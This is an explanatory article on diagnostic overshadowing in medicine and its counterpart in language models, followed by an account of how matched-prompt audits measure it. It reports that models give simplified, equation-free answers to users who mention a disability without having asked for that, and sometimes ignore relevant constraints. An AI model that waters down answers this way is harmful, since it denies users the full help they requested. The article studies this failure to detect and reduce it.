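# Diagnostic overshadowing in language models

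## What diagnostic overshadowing means in medicine and in language models

In medicine, diagnostic overshadowing is the mistake of attributing a patient's new symptom to a condition already on record and so missing its real cause. A common example is a patient who bangs their head because of a dental abscess but cannot communicate the pain. The doctor takes the behaviour for a psychiatric problem and prescribes medication. Beasley and Baker, in *Challenges in Assessing Persons with IDD* (intellectual and developmental disabilities), warn clinicians against dismissing self-injury as something autistic people simply do. They regard self-injury at any frequency as a sign of distress and tell clinicians to rule out medical causes.

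Large language models can make a similar mistake about their users. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance. A user asks how to configure JAWS, a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud for blind people), to handle blocks of code well. In the same conversation, the user then asks for a derivation of the Black-Scholes equation, a standard tool for pricing stock options, and names the mathematical methods to use. When the user asked only the second question, the model produced the derivation, with each step in symbols, the final equation and its solution. When the JAWS question came first, the model produced no equations. It gave a description of a balance between stock and option, a comparison with an insurance policy, and an offer to go into the mathematics or stay at the conceptual level. The user had not asked for a simpler answer,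 and screen readers can read properly formatted mathematics aloud. This example was chosen for its large effect, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

For models the medical term is an analogy, and most researchers use other names, such as "irrelevant personalization" or "personalization bias". Upadhyay and colleagues use "epistemic infantilization" for a loss of technical depth after a user mentions a disability. A *user attribute* is a fact about the person asking, such as a disability, race, gender, age or health history. An *irrelevant attribute* is one that does not change what a correct and useful answer to the question would contain. Overshadowing occurs when an irrelevant attribute changes the model's answer. Sometimes the attribute appears in the answer, which is *irrelevant personalization* in the narrow sense. But it can also change the answer without appearing in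 it, as the user's screen reader did in the Black-Scholes case.

### The clinical experiments

The term dates from 1982. The psychologists Reiss, Levitan and Szyszko wanted to know why people with intellectual disabilities received so little mental health care relative to their apparent need. They suspected that the disability was so conspicuous that clinicians overlooked everything else. *A Comparison of Methodologies in a Diagnostic Overshadowing Study* (Thomas, 2003) describes the two experiments they ran.

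In the first, 48 psychologists read a case of about 70 words. A man who commuted by bus to his job in a fast-food restaurant took the wrong bus home, ended up in a high-crime area and was robbed. After that he refused to take the bus and quit his job. The story suggests a phobia with an obvious cause. Every psychologist read the same story, but the introduction came in three versions: the man had an intellectual disability, was an alcoholic of average intelligence, or was of average intelligence with no other significant problem. The psychologists then rated how likely he was to be psychotic, neurotic, tense, emotionally disturbed or irrational. They rated every label except "tense" significantly lower when the introduction said he had an intellectual disability than in either of the other versions.

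The second experiment used two longer cases of about 200 words each, one suggesting schizophrenia and the other avoidant personality disorder. Between 10 and 15 psychologists rated each version. The disability again lowered the ratings for schizophrenia, psychosis, personality disorder and emotional disturbance. The psychologists also thought that the client with the disability would benefit less from long-term psychotherapy. Lewendon (2004), in *The Effect of Overshadowing Bias on Individual Decision Making and Referral Pathways*, adds that the first experiment received 48 replies to 120 questionnaires, while the second had a return rate of 88 percent (53 psychologists) and based its cases on the symptoms of real patients.

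Reiss and his co-authors deliberately made the disability a poor explanation. In the version with the disability, the man had travelled to work by public transport for over a year, so an inability to commute could not account for his refusal. They counted an attribution to the disability as overshadowing only when the case did not support it.

Researchers now use the same method on language models. In *counterfactual substitution*, they ask the same question twice, changing, adding or removing only the user attribute, and compare the two answers, which form a *matched pair*. Any strengths or weaknesses of this design therefore apply to both the medical evidence and the model evidence. A model is a better test subject in one respect, because a researcher can give it both versions in separate conversations and it retains nothing of the first when it answers the second. Each psychologist in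 1982 saw only one introduction, since anyone who read two would have guessed the purpose, so the experimenters had to compare groups of people.

Lewendon counts eleven published studies of the clinical effect, all of which found some degree of overshadowing. Some of them extend it to hearing impairment, brain injury, epilepsy, AIDS and cancer. In a meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Mental Retardation*, White and colleagues (1995) judged the effect reliable and small to moderate, but they found no studies of clinicians in real practice. *Diagnostic overshadowing reviewed and reconsidered* (2001) raises a similar concern, that nobody had demonstrated the effect outside a single method. Two of the unpublished dissertations Lewendon lists used other methods and found no overshadowing. One researcher interviewed 48 psychologists instead of mailing them a form, and the other used a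 new kind of case and scoring with 125 psychologists.

Later work has further weakened the evidence for overshadowing. Of the 25 studies in the systematic review *Diagnostic Overshadowing of Psychological Disorders in People With Intellectual Disability* (2024), a third showed no overshadowing, and the reviewers graded the quality of the evidence as low. Dell'Armo and Tassé (2025), in *How intellectual disability may bias psychologists' clinical impressions*, repeated the experiment with 318 licensed psychologists, who answered in their own words as well as on rating scales. The psychologists rated schizophrenia as slightly less likely when the client had an intellectual disability, but 96 percent of those who saw that client still considered a mental health diagnosis in their free answers. A shift in ratings can therefore leave the practical judgement largely unchanged, which matters for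 anyone who audits a model by comparing scores.

### From intellectual disability to physical illness

The meaning of the term has widened since 1982. Hallyburton (2022), in *Diagnostic overshadowing*, traces the main change to a 2006 report by the Disability Rights Commission, a British public body. The report applied the term to physical complaints that staff attributed to a mental health problem or a learning disability and so did not investigate. Most later writers on psychiatric patients borrow their definition from a 2008 editorial by Jones, Howard and Thornicroft. Clinicians have since used the term for cases where one mental illness hides another or one physical illness hides another.

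The 1982 method has also been used to study physical illness. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (Liberati, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 60 nurses read about a man with a possible heart attack. Nurses who also read that he took medication for schizophrenia put the chance of a heart attack at 35.0 percent on average, compared with 50.6 percent among those who read of no psychiatric medication. Medication for anxiety made almost no difference (49.5 percent).

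Most of their systematic review concerns real patients. Of 37 studies with a sound comparison group, 29 linked a mental health condition to a significantly higher risk of a missed or late diagnosis. Among patients in England with warning signs of colon cancer, the median time from consultation to diagnosis was 224 days for those with a mental health condition and 126 days for those without. Overshadowing is not necessarily the cause of such delays, since people with a mental illness may also go to the doctor later. Fifteen studies avoided this problem by looking only at what happened after patients reached a health service, and fourteen of those found some evidence of a greater risk of error. However, only one had independent confirmation that a clinician had made a mistake.

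Liberati and colleagues left out people with intellectual disabilities, the group for whom Reiss coined the term. *A literature review of cancer diagnostic tests and treatments* reports that doctors often find cancer at a more advanced stage in this group, but lower rates of routine screening, rather than overshadowing, could explain this. Interviews give more direct evidence of overshadowing. For *Although I'm mentally ill*, Schäfer, Mües and colleagues (2026) interviewed 85 patients, carers and professionals in Austria, Greece, Poland and Spain. An Austrian care worker described a psychiatric patient who had to insist on an examination until a doctor took him seriously and found a small tumour, which surgeons could still remove.

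### How facts about a user reach a model

A language model gets the label from its input text, much as a clinician gets it from a patient's file. The form of this text explains why an incidental fact can affect the model's response so much.

For every reply, the chat application sends the model one long text. It usually starts with the developer's instructions. A *user profile* (a stored summary of facts about the user) and *retrieved memory* (passages the system has looked up from earlier conversations) may come next, followed by the earlier turns of the current conversation and then the new question. Markers show where each part begins and whose turn it is, but the model processes everything as a single sequence.

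An attribute can enter this sequence as a *disclosed attribute*, which the user states, or as an *inferred attribute*, which the model guesses from wording, a name or earlier conversation. For example, a model might guess that a user is blind from a question about screen-reader settings. People often have good reasons to disclose. In the interview study *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant said: "I tell AI my disability. I tell people when they ask." Assistants don't ask, so users volunteer the fact when a task calls for it. Another participant, who has hearing loss, saw little need to mention it when typing, because text is already accessible, but would be more inclined to mention it to a voice assistant. Problems start when the disclosure remains in the conversation after the task that justified it is over.

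The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If *c* stands for the whole assembled text and *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ for the tokens of the answer so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(*y*ₜ₊₁ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ)

The disclosure is part of *c*, which enters the calculation for every token. No separate step removes sentences irrelevant to the question. The disclosure also has an indirect effect, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. The answer to the screen-reader user began by calling the Black-Scholes model "essentially a framework for figuring out how much an option should cost". A page of stochastic calculus is unlikely to follow that opening, even if the earlier question about JAWS had no further influence.

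The disclosure does not have to change the answer noticeably, however, because training can teach a model to give an irrelevant sentence almost no weight. In a second pair from Upadhyay and colleagues, a user first asked for help with voice-dictation software and then asked how ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs, lower blood pressure. The answer kept all its technical vocabulary, and its reading level hardly changed.

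Not every change in an answer comes from the attribute. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so two answers to the identical prompt will differ, and the size of this difference is the *noise floor*. An extra sentence on any topic also changes *c*. A careful comparison therefore includes a *neutral self-description*, a harmless statement about the user of similar length to the disclosure. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay and colleagues disclosed the disability either in a short sentence directly before the question or in an earlier turn on another topic, and the earlier turn changed the answers more. They suggest that the disability may continue to affect how the model interprets later, unrelated questions. But they acknowledge that their comparison answers had no earlier turn, so some of the extra change may come from the longer conversation.

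### A strict and a broad sense

In the strict sense, a model overshadows when it wrongly treats the attribute as the cause of a user's problem. For example, a user whose profile mentions an anxiety disorder describes chest pain, and the model attributes it to panic without considering the heart. Doctors make the same mistake, and researchers have tested models for it with psychiatric case descriptions much like those of 1982. The strict sense also covers non-medical questions. If a 75-year-old reports that a program keeps crashing and the model assumes, based only on the user's age, that they are pressing the wrong button, it is making the same kind of mistake.

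In the broad sense, the irrelevant attribute worsens the answer in some other way, making it simpler, more cautious, off-topic or wrong. The Black-Scholes answer fits this sense because the user had no problem for the model to explain. Schäfer and colleagues make a similar distinction between their interviewees' experiences. They use "diagnostic overshadowing" only when someone attributes physical symptoms to a psychiatric diagnosis. They treat experiences like that of an Austrian interviewee, who saw officials' attitudes change once they learned of a borderline diagnosis, as a wider bias.

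The medical comparison becomes less helpful as the term is used more broadly. A later scan can show that a doctor missed a tumour. When a model has no diagnosis to make, often its answer can only be compared with the one it gives when the prompt omits the attribute, and that answer may itself be poor. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that a short answer can be correct and still count as a loss on their measure.

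The other weak point is the word "overshadowing", which suggests that one thing hides another from somebody's view. Upadhyay and colleagues observed only the models' answers, not their internals or training data, and they do not claim that a model inferred anything about the user's abilities. They hypothesize that models may have learned to confuse accessible formatting with simpler content, that models drop notation as a shortcut to simplicity, or that training texts rarely mention a disability alongside expert-level material.

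The mechanism is not settled in clinicians either. If the bias arose because the disability is conspicuous, it should shrink steadily as the client's IQ rises. Spengler, Strohmer and Prout tested this in 1990 with 57 rehabilitation counsellors and, in Lewendon's account, found overshadowing at an IQ of 58, none at 70 or 80, and no linear trend. Researchers can at least ask clinicians what influenced them. In a 1984 study by Alford and Locke, psychologists rated how much the client's intellectual level had affected their assessment. Those who had read about a disability gave it more weight, so they were to some extent aware of its influence. A researcher can ask a model the same question, but its reply is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the first answer.

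## How to decide that an attribute is irrelevant

A matched pair can show that a disclosure changed an answer, but to call the change an error, a researcher also has to judge that the attribute should have made no difference. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI recommendations to customers, notes that extra context can alter a recommendation without improving it.

One way to decide whether an attribute is irrelevant is to imagine an expert who has written a correct answer and then learns of the attribute. The attribute is irrelevant unless the expert would change the answer's content, meaning the facts, the steps or the advice. If the expert would change only the format, such as the layout or the way equations are written, the model should adapt the format and leave the content alone.

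Whether an attribute is relevant depends on the question. A user's blindness has no bearing on a physics derivation, but it matters when they ask which phone to buy.

### Four cases

In one example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a user who is blind and uses a screen reader asks about the Higgs boson. As in the Black-Scholes case, the model left out nearly all the formal content, such as the equations for particle masses, and described an "invisible medium" and a "ripple" instead. An expert might change the markup of the equations but would have no reason to drop them. Upadhyay and colleagues assume that no sensory or motor disability justifies less technical depth, and they base their main comparison on these disabilities. They treat their results for autism, ADHD and dyslexia as exploratory because some of those prompts mention a preference for structured or plain language, which is close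 to a request for it. The sensory group also includes a less clear case, a deaf user whose first language is American Sign Language and whose second is English. An expert might choose simpler English for this user while keeping all of the physics.

Ethnicity is irrelevant when a symptom needs attention in anyone. For example, anyone who has had a dry cough for three months, is losing weight and gets breathless on exertion should see a doctor. Identifying the disease is harder. *MedQA-MM* (2026) includes the case of a 52-year-old woman with these symptoms who has never smoked, along with medical images and five possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis is a rare tumour. When the researchers added a descriptor of race or ethnicity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini changed its diagnosis. Two of the wrong options, sarcoidosis and tuberculosis, are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so ethnicity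 might be a reasonable clue before anyone has looked at the images, but it does not change the correct answer afterwards. The researchers chose this case for its clear effect, so it does not show how often such changes occur.

Age is relevant to many drug doses, because older people's kidneys usually clear drugs more slowly. Body weight can matter too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked a model to make the smallest plausible change to a patient that would make a different answer to a medical question correct. One question concerned the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and its answer rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In another question, about a tissue finding, it changed the patient from a man to a 24-year-old woman, and its answer stayed the same. A model that gave both heparin patients the same dose would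 treat them equally, but the dose would be wrong for one of them.

The last case is disputed. If a tired user is unsure whether to join coworkers for drinks, should the advice change when the user mentions being autistic? Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, found that models recommended declining more often after this disclosure. The researchers showed examples of such changes to 11 autistic adults. One welcomed the caution and did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants approved of cautious advice in one situation and found it paternalistic in another.

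Wohn and colleagues think ignoring the disclosure would be strange, since people who mention autism in such a question presumably expect it to matter. Imagining an expert's answer is little help here, because good advice depends on what the user wants from the evening, and the user hasn't said.

### Ways to check the judgement

Experts can judge whether an attribute is relevant to each question. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), physicians and health equity specialists compared the answers of Google's Med-PaLM 2 model to pairs of medical questions that differed only in the patient's identity or other context. They judged whether the ideal answers should differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether they saw bias. When they thought the ideal answer should stay the same, they reported more bias in pairs whose answers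 differed in content. When they thought it should change, the bias they reported had no clear relation to how similar the answers were. These results fit the idea that a difference is an error only if the attribute is irrelevant. But the equity specialists said more often than the physicians that the ideal answers should differ, so the number of errors an audit finds depends partly on who the raters are.

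Experts also overlook errors. In a separate test, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended race-adjusted formulas for kidney function, although the newer recommended formulas leave race out. Many doctors once used the adjusted formulas routinely and would have called race relevant. An expert's judgement of relevance can therefore become outdated.

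Using questions with a fixed correct answer avoids disagreement among raters. If the correct diagnosis in *MedQA-MM* is the same for every ethnicity, any other diagnosis is an error. However, most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key, and checking against a key does not detect a loss of depth. For example, the Higgs answer without equations may have contained no false statements.

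Researchers can also write the case so that the attribute is irrelevant, as Reiss and his co-authors did with the man who had commuted by public transport for over a year. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this idea to emergency departments, where staff decide who needs treatment first. The researchers added one phrase to each case, for example that the patient needed an interpreter or had no insurance, and kept the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings the same. Neither fact makes a patient more or less ill, so the urgency rating should not change. Other parts of an answer might reasonably change, for example to include arranging an interpreter, so this method suits narrow questions, such as how urgent a case is, better than open requests for advice.

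An option that takes less work is to have a model decide whether the attribute matters before it answers, but this check may share the fault it is meant to catch. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with questions about social groups and found that a model's tendency to treat all groups alike could reappear in the check. Even when they supplied the correct verdict on relevance, the final answer did not always improve.

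In a case like the party invitation, the obvious way to decide whether an attribute is relevant is to ask the people the advice concerns. Two participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* judged a reminder of their disability by whether it related to the question. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it mentioned the disability, while the other doubted that anyone could specify relevance in advance. Such interviews involve few people, who often disagree. They are also less useful for medical questions, because a patient usually can't check a drug dose. People's answers also depend on how the advice is presented. Several of Wohn's participants assumed the models were being condescending when they saw bar charts of the recommendations, but judged them less harshly after reading a model's explanation.

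People may also object to the use of an attribute that is relevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personalised assistants, separates irrelevant personalisation from inappropriate personalisation, such as revealing a sensitive inference about the user. Similarly, one participant in the disclosure interviews didn't mind an assistant knowing about their skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health", however useful the information might be later.

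### Ignoring an attribute that matters

Five of the twelve participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* had experienced the opposite error, in which an assistant ignored a physical constraint they had told it about. One of them uses a power wheelchair and had discussed their muscular dystrophy with the assistant. When they later said they felt unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another participant, who cannot stand, asked about a medication and got a warning not to stand up too quickly.

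Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, looked for neglect on a larger scale. They asked 17 models 35 questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible to people with disabilities. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked which of nine categories of disability each answer mentioned. On average, answers mentioned from 44 percent of the categories, for a small Qwen model, to 64 percent, for GPT-4.1. Depending on the model, 74 to 94 percent of answers mentioned impaired vision, but only 11 to 34 percent mentioned impaired speech. No answer from any model gave detailed guidance on genetic and developmental disorders.

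The figures probably overstate how little the models know. Each answer could be at most 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words, which leaves little room to cover nine categories. Even when the researchers gave four smaller models a prompt that listed all nine, coverage rose by only three to five percentage points. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, judged the answers and scored highest, although a second model's judgements of coverage mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's. The questions were about accessibility, so they already directed the models' attention to disability. Answers about exercise or cooking could neglect disabled readers more, and this audit would not detect it.

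A test that only checks whether answers are identical cannot detect neglect. A system that deleted every personal fact before the model saw the question would pass, because its answers to each matched pair would be the same apart from random variation. But it would also give both heparin patients the same dose and recommend a walk to the wheelchair user.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that 32 had this weakness, because they rewarded models for treating all groups alike. It also introduced eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of each set. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear at work may refuse to let an applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable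 allowance for religious practice.

In the half where the groups differ, let *A* be the number of questions on which the model picks the correct group, *B* the number on which it picks the wrong group, and *C* the number on which it sees no difference. In the other half, *D* and *E* count the questions on which it wrongly picks one group or the other. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

difference awareness = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

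contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

A good model needs high scores for both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes between groups correctly answers every question in the half where they should be treated alike, but its difference awareness is zero. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a difference, has a difference awareness of 1. However, its contextual awareness is only 0.5, because 1,000 of its 2,000 picks are on questions where there is no difference.

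GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, two models from 2024, scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. After such an instruction, a model could deny that women were overrepresented in an occupation, even though it had correctly said so before. Zhang and colleagues argue that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule, so these failures do not prove that models cannot recognise the differences. Their method, which has models first decide whether the groups differ, gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

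The scores depend heavily on wording, at least in small models. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B's contextual awareness score on one question set ranged from 0.017 to 0.891 across 22 versions of the prompt. Most of the questions also concern people described in the prompt, so they give only indirect evidence of how a model treats facts about the person asking.

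### When a group statistic is evidence

Some attributes matter only because they are statistically associated with a disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base rate of a disease is 4 in 100 among a clinic's patients from one ethnic group and 1 in 100 among those from another. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of its probability in people with the disease to its probability in people without it. A symptom with a ratio of 5 raises the probabilities to about 17 and 5 percent. If the disease is dangerous, patients from both groups need a test, so the difference in base rates does not change the advice. A positive test result with a ratio of 200 then raises the probabilities to about 98 and 91 percent. Ethnicity still slightly affects the probability, but the diagnosis is now the same for both groups.

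A base rate is legitimate evidence about an individual when it is accurate, concerns the thing in question and could still change the decision. It becomes a stereotype when a model treats it as a known fact about the person, or keeps relying on it after the person has given better evidence. The user with the party invitation has already said how they feel, and a model can ask what they want. Wohn and colleagues point out that such questions also burden users.

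However, the accuracy of a pattern does not settle whether the attribute is relevant. One of Wohn's participants complained that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody", and participants raised this objection even to patterns they thought were partly true. If 60 percent of autistic people would rather skip the drinks, a model that always recommends the likelier preference will tell all of them to stay at home, which is the wrong advice for the other 40 percent.

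Other disputes concern values, which statistics cannot settle. Wang and colleagues separate *descriptive* questions, which ask how the world is, from *normative* ones, which ask how it should be. That Black Americans are underrepresented among university teachers is a descriptive claim. Whether anyone should make a special effort to change this is a normative question, yet the benchmark counts only one answer as correct. They accept that people with other values may prefer to leave such questions out. A low score on these questions may reflect disagreement about policy rather than a failure to notice a relevant attribute.

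### Can anyone change only the attribute?

Counterfactual substitution assumes that a researcher can change an attribute and hold everything else fixed. Research on discrimination relies on the same assumption. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. In 2020, the United States Supreme Court described a similar test for sex discrimination, which involves changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

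The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this way of thinking in 2018, and later developed the criticism with Hu. Saying that race caused worse treatment requires being able to change race alone, which they argue is impossible because race consists partly of social norms about names, schooling and work. Changing an applicant's race therefore also changes what those details mean. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, has a different social meaning on a white applicant's résumé. On this view, it is incoherent to compare two applicants who differ only in race.

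One reply is that experiments change something narrower than race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes swapping names on job applications as an intervention on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) accepts more of the criticism and lets a person's other circumstances change along with the attribute.

Mossé and colleagues find the narrower reading inadequate and propose that race is an abstraction over more specific features, much as red is an abstraction over crimson and scarlet. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. On this view, changing race means changing some of the features that constitute it. Researchers must state which ones, and others can challenge the choice on factual or moral grounds. This answers the logical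 objection, but Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the hardest decision to the researcher.

Audits of language models avoid part of the problem because a researcher can change one sentence in a prompt, and any difference beyond the noise floor is an effect of that sentence. It may not be an effect of the attribute, since a name can suggest class or age as well as race. The new sentence may also change the meaning of the rest of the prompt. "Describe this chart" is a different request once the user has said that they are blind. Judging relevance therefore requires reading both complete prompts rather than working from a list of attributes.

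## How matched-prompt audits measure the effect

Once a researcher has judged that an attribute is irrelevant to a set of questions, an audit can measure how much the attribute changes the answers. Let *q* be a question, *n* a neutral self-description, *a* the disclosure and *S* a score for the quality of an answer. The effect of the disclosure on one question is

Δ(*q*) = E[*S* | *q*, *n*, *a*] − E[*S* | *q*, *n*]

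where E means the average over all the answers the model might give to the same prompt. In words, Δ is mean quality with the attribute minus mean quality with only a neutral self-description. A negative value means that the disclosure made the answer worse. Averaging Δ over all the questions gives one figure for the whole audit, but that figure can be close to zero when the disclosure helps on some questions and does harm on others.

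The design is older than language models and comes partly from hiring audits like the résumé experiment described above. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a similar audit on five models, using job applications, loan applications and emergency cases under 40 different names. The design also draws on *Counterfactual Fairness*, which defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applying that definition requires a causal model of everything else that group membership affects, and Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues point out in *Instability Floors* (2026) that swapping a phrase does not provide one.

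### Choosing the questions

The attribute should not change the right answer, and the questions should be hard enough to reveal a loss of quality. Upadhyay and colleagues chose 500 questions from ten subjects, in five bands of difficulty up to graduate level, because a full answer to such questions usually needs a proof, technical terms or a long argument. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, added identities to social media posts about distress and suicidal thoughts. They first removed every post that already mentioned attributes such as the writer's race, religion or disability, because an added sentence might have contradicted the post.

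Researchers also need to choose the questions before they know which ones produce an effect. When Upadhyay and colleagues extended their audit to commercial models, they used 66 of the combinations of question and disclosure that had produced large changes in other models. Testing these combinations can show that commercial models fail in the same way, but not how often they do.

### Conveying the attribute

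A researcher can convey an attribute in at least six ways, which differ in how natural they are and in what else they change.

| Method | Example | Realism | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "I am deaf and rely on captions", then a physics question | Low when the question is unrelated | Adds a sentence, which may suggest that the fact should matter |
| Earlier turn | A question about screen-reader settings, then the physics question | High for long conversations | Length and topic of the conversation, and the model's own earlier answer |
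| Stored profile | A memory line giving the user's race and gender | Moderate, since real profiles hold many facts | Little, apart from the blunt wording of the label |
| Name | A memory line with the first name Tyrone | High, since accounts and medical notes contain names | May also suggest class, age or religion |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | High for people who write this way | The grammar and formality of the question itself |
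| Real past conversation | A user's earlier chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power | Highest | Length, topic, tone and reading level |

The more realistic methods usually change more things at once. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how much the choice of method affects the result. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries or the law, and conveyed race and gender through names, past conversations and explicit profile lines, and race also through dialect. For each model and type of advice, they identified the group that most methods showed the model favouring. A single method disagreed with that majority in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. An audit that uses only one method therefore has a substantial chance of getting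 even the direction of a difference wrong.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. OLMo2-7B never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Its answers must have depended on the grammar or wording, without any measurable guess about race. A researcher who saw only the final answers might have attributed the differences to race.

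Audits that vary names need several for each group, because one name may have associations that others from the same group lack. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each combination of race and sex in six cases of their own and ten names in 50 cases written by a clinician. Names also leave out much of what distinguishes real users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which varies the name in a chatbot's memory, acknowledges that this method misses differences between groups in writing style and choice of topic.

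Past conversations include those differences, but researchers can't change a real person's race while keeping the conversation the same. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) instead compares conversations from many people and uses a statistical model to separate the effect of the identity being studied from the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. This is closer to an observational study than to counterfactual substitution, because any difference between users that the statistical model omits can still distort the result.

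### Why an audit needs three arms

A disclosure gives the model the attribute, but it also adds personal information where there was none. To separate these effects, an audit needs three versions of each prompt, called arms:

- *No description:* the question alone.
- *Neutral description:* a neutral self-description, then the question.
- *Disclosure:* the same self-description, the disclosure, then the question.

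The difference between the neutral arm and the question alone is the effect of describing oneself at all, and the difference between the disclosure arm and the neutral arm is Δ. Without the neutral arm, a researcher might attribute a friendlier, less technical style to the disability when any personal remark would have produced it. Researchers also need the bare question to check whether the "neutral" statement is neutral. "I'm a student" is probably harmless before a question about insomnia, but it could make a physics answer less advanced.

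Goel and colleagues used a variant of this design with 16 conditions. One had no disclosure, two had the neutral statements "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher", and the rest named either a marginalized identity, such as "gay" or "disabled", or a majority identity, such as "straight" or "White". The identity replaces the neutral statement instead of following it, which keeps the prompts about equally long. In designs where the disclosure follows the neutral statement, the neutral arm should include a second harmless sentence to match the length. If the disclosure comes in an earlier turn, the neutral arm needs an earlier turn too, perhaps a question about a code editor's font settings.

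Even a one-word swap needs a control, because models react to small changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. On one set of triage questions, which ask how much care a patient needs, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of tokens affected by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 percent. A control paraphrase should therefore change about as much text as the swap does.

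Repeatedly sampling the original prompt can't replace comparing the edit with a paraphrase. Across 24 combinations of model, edit and triage question, Yang and colleagues found 14 effects larger than the models' random variation, but 12 disappeared when they compared the edit with a paraphrase. But the paraphrase test may be too strict. If a paraphrase accidentally alters the meaning of a medical case, the answers change for a good reason, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect.

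An audit that finds no effect should also show that it could have detected one. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the answer changed in 87 percent of cases for one model and 96 percent for another. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, which had almost no effect on the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their rankings. Their analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 places at 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

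### Sampling answers and measuring the noise floor

One answer per prompt gives a poor estimate of E[*S*], so researchers should sample several. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this helps. With *N* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance of the mean score is

(variance between questions + variance within a question / *K*) / *N*

If answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to easy, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the differences between questions remain, so after a few answers per question the money is better spent on more questions.

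Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, would take less computation, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. A model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time at its normal setting may do so every time at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature also doesn't always remove the randomness. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested four models on their own computer at temperature zero, and three repeated every decision exactly. But a model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons, probably because the server's rounding errors depend on which other requests it is processing.

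Researchers must therefore measure the noise floor on the system they are auditing, with the same settings as the audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with nothing changed between runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt contained no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

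Many audits report a *flip rate*, the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. For a yes-or-no decision, let *p*₁ be the probability of "yes" without the disclosure and *p*₂ the probability with it. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two prompts + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

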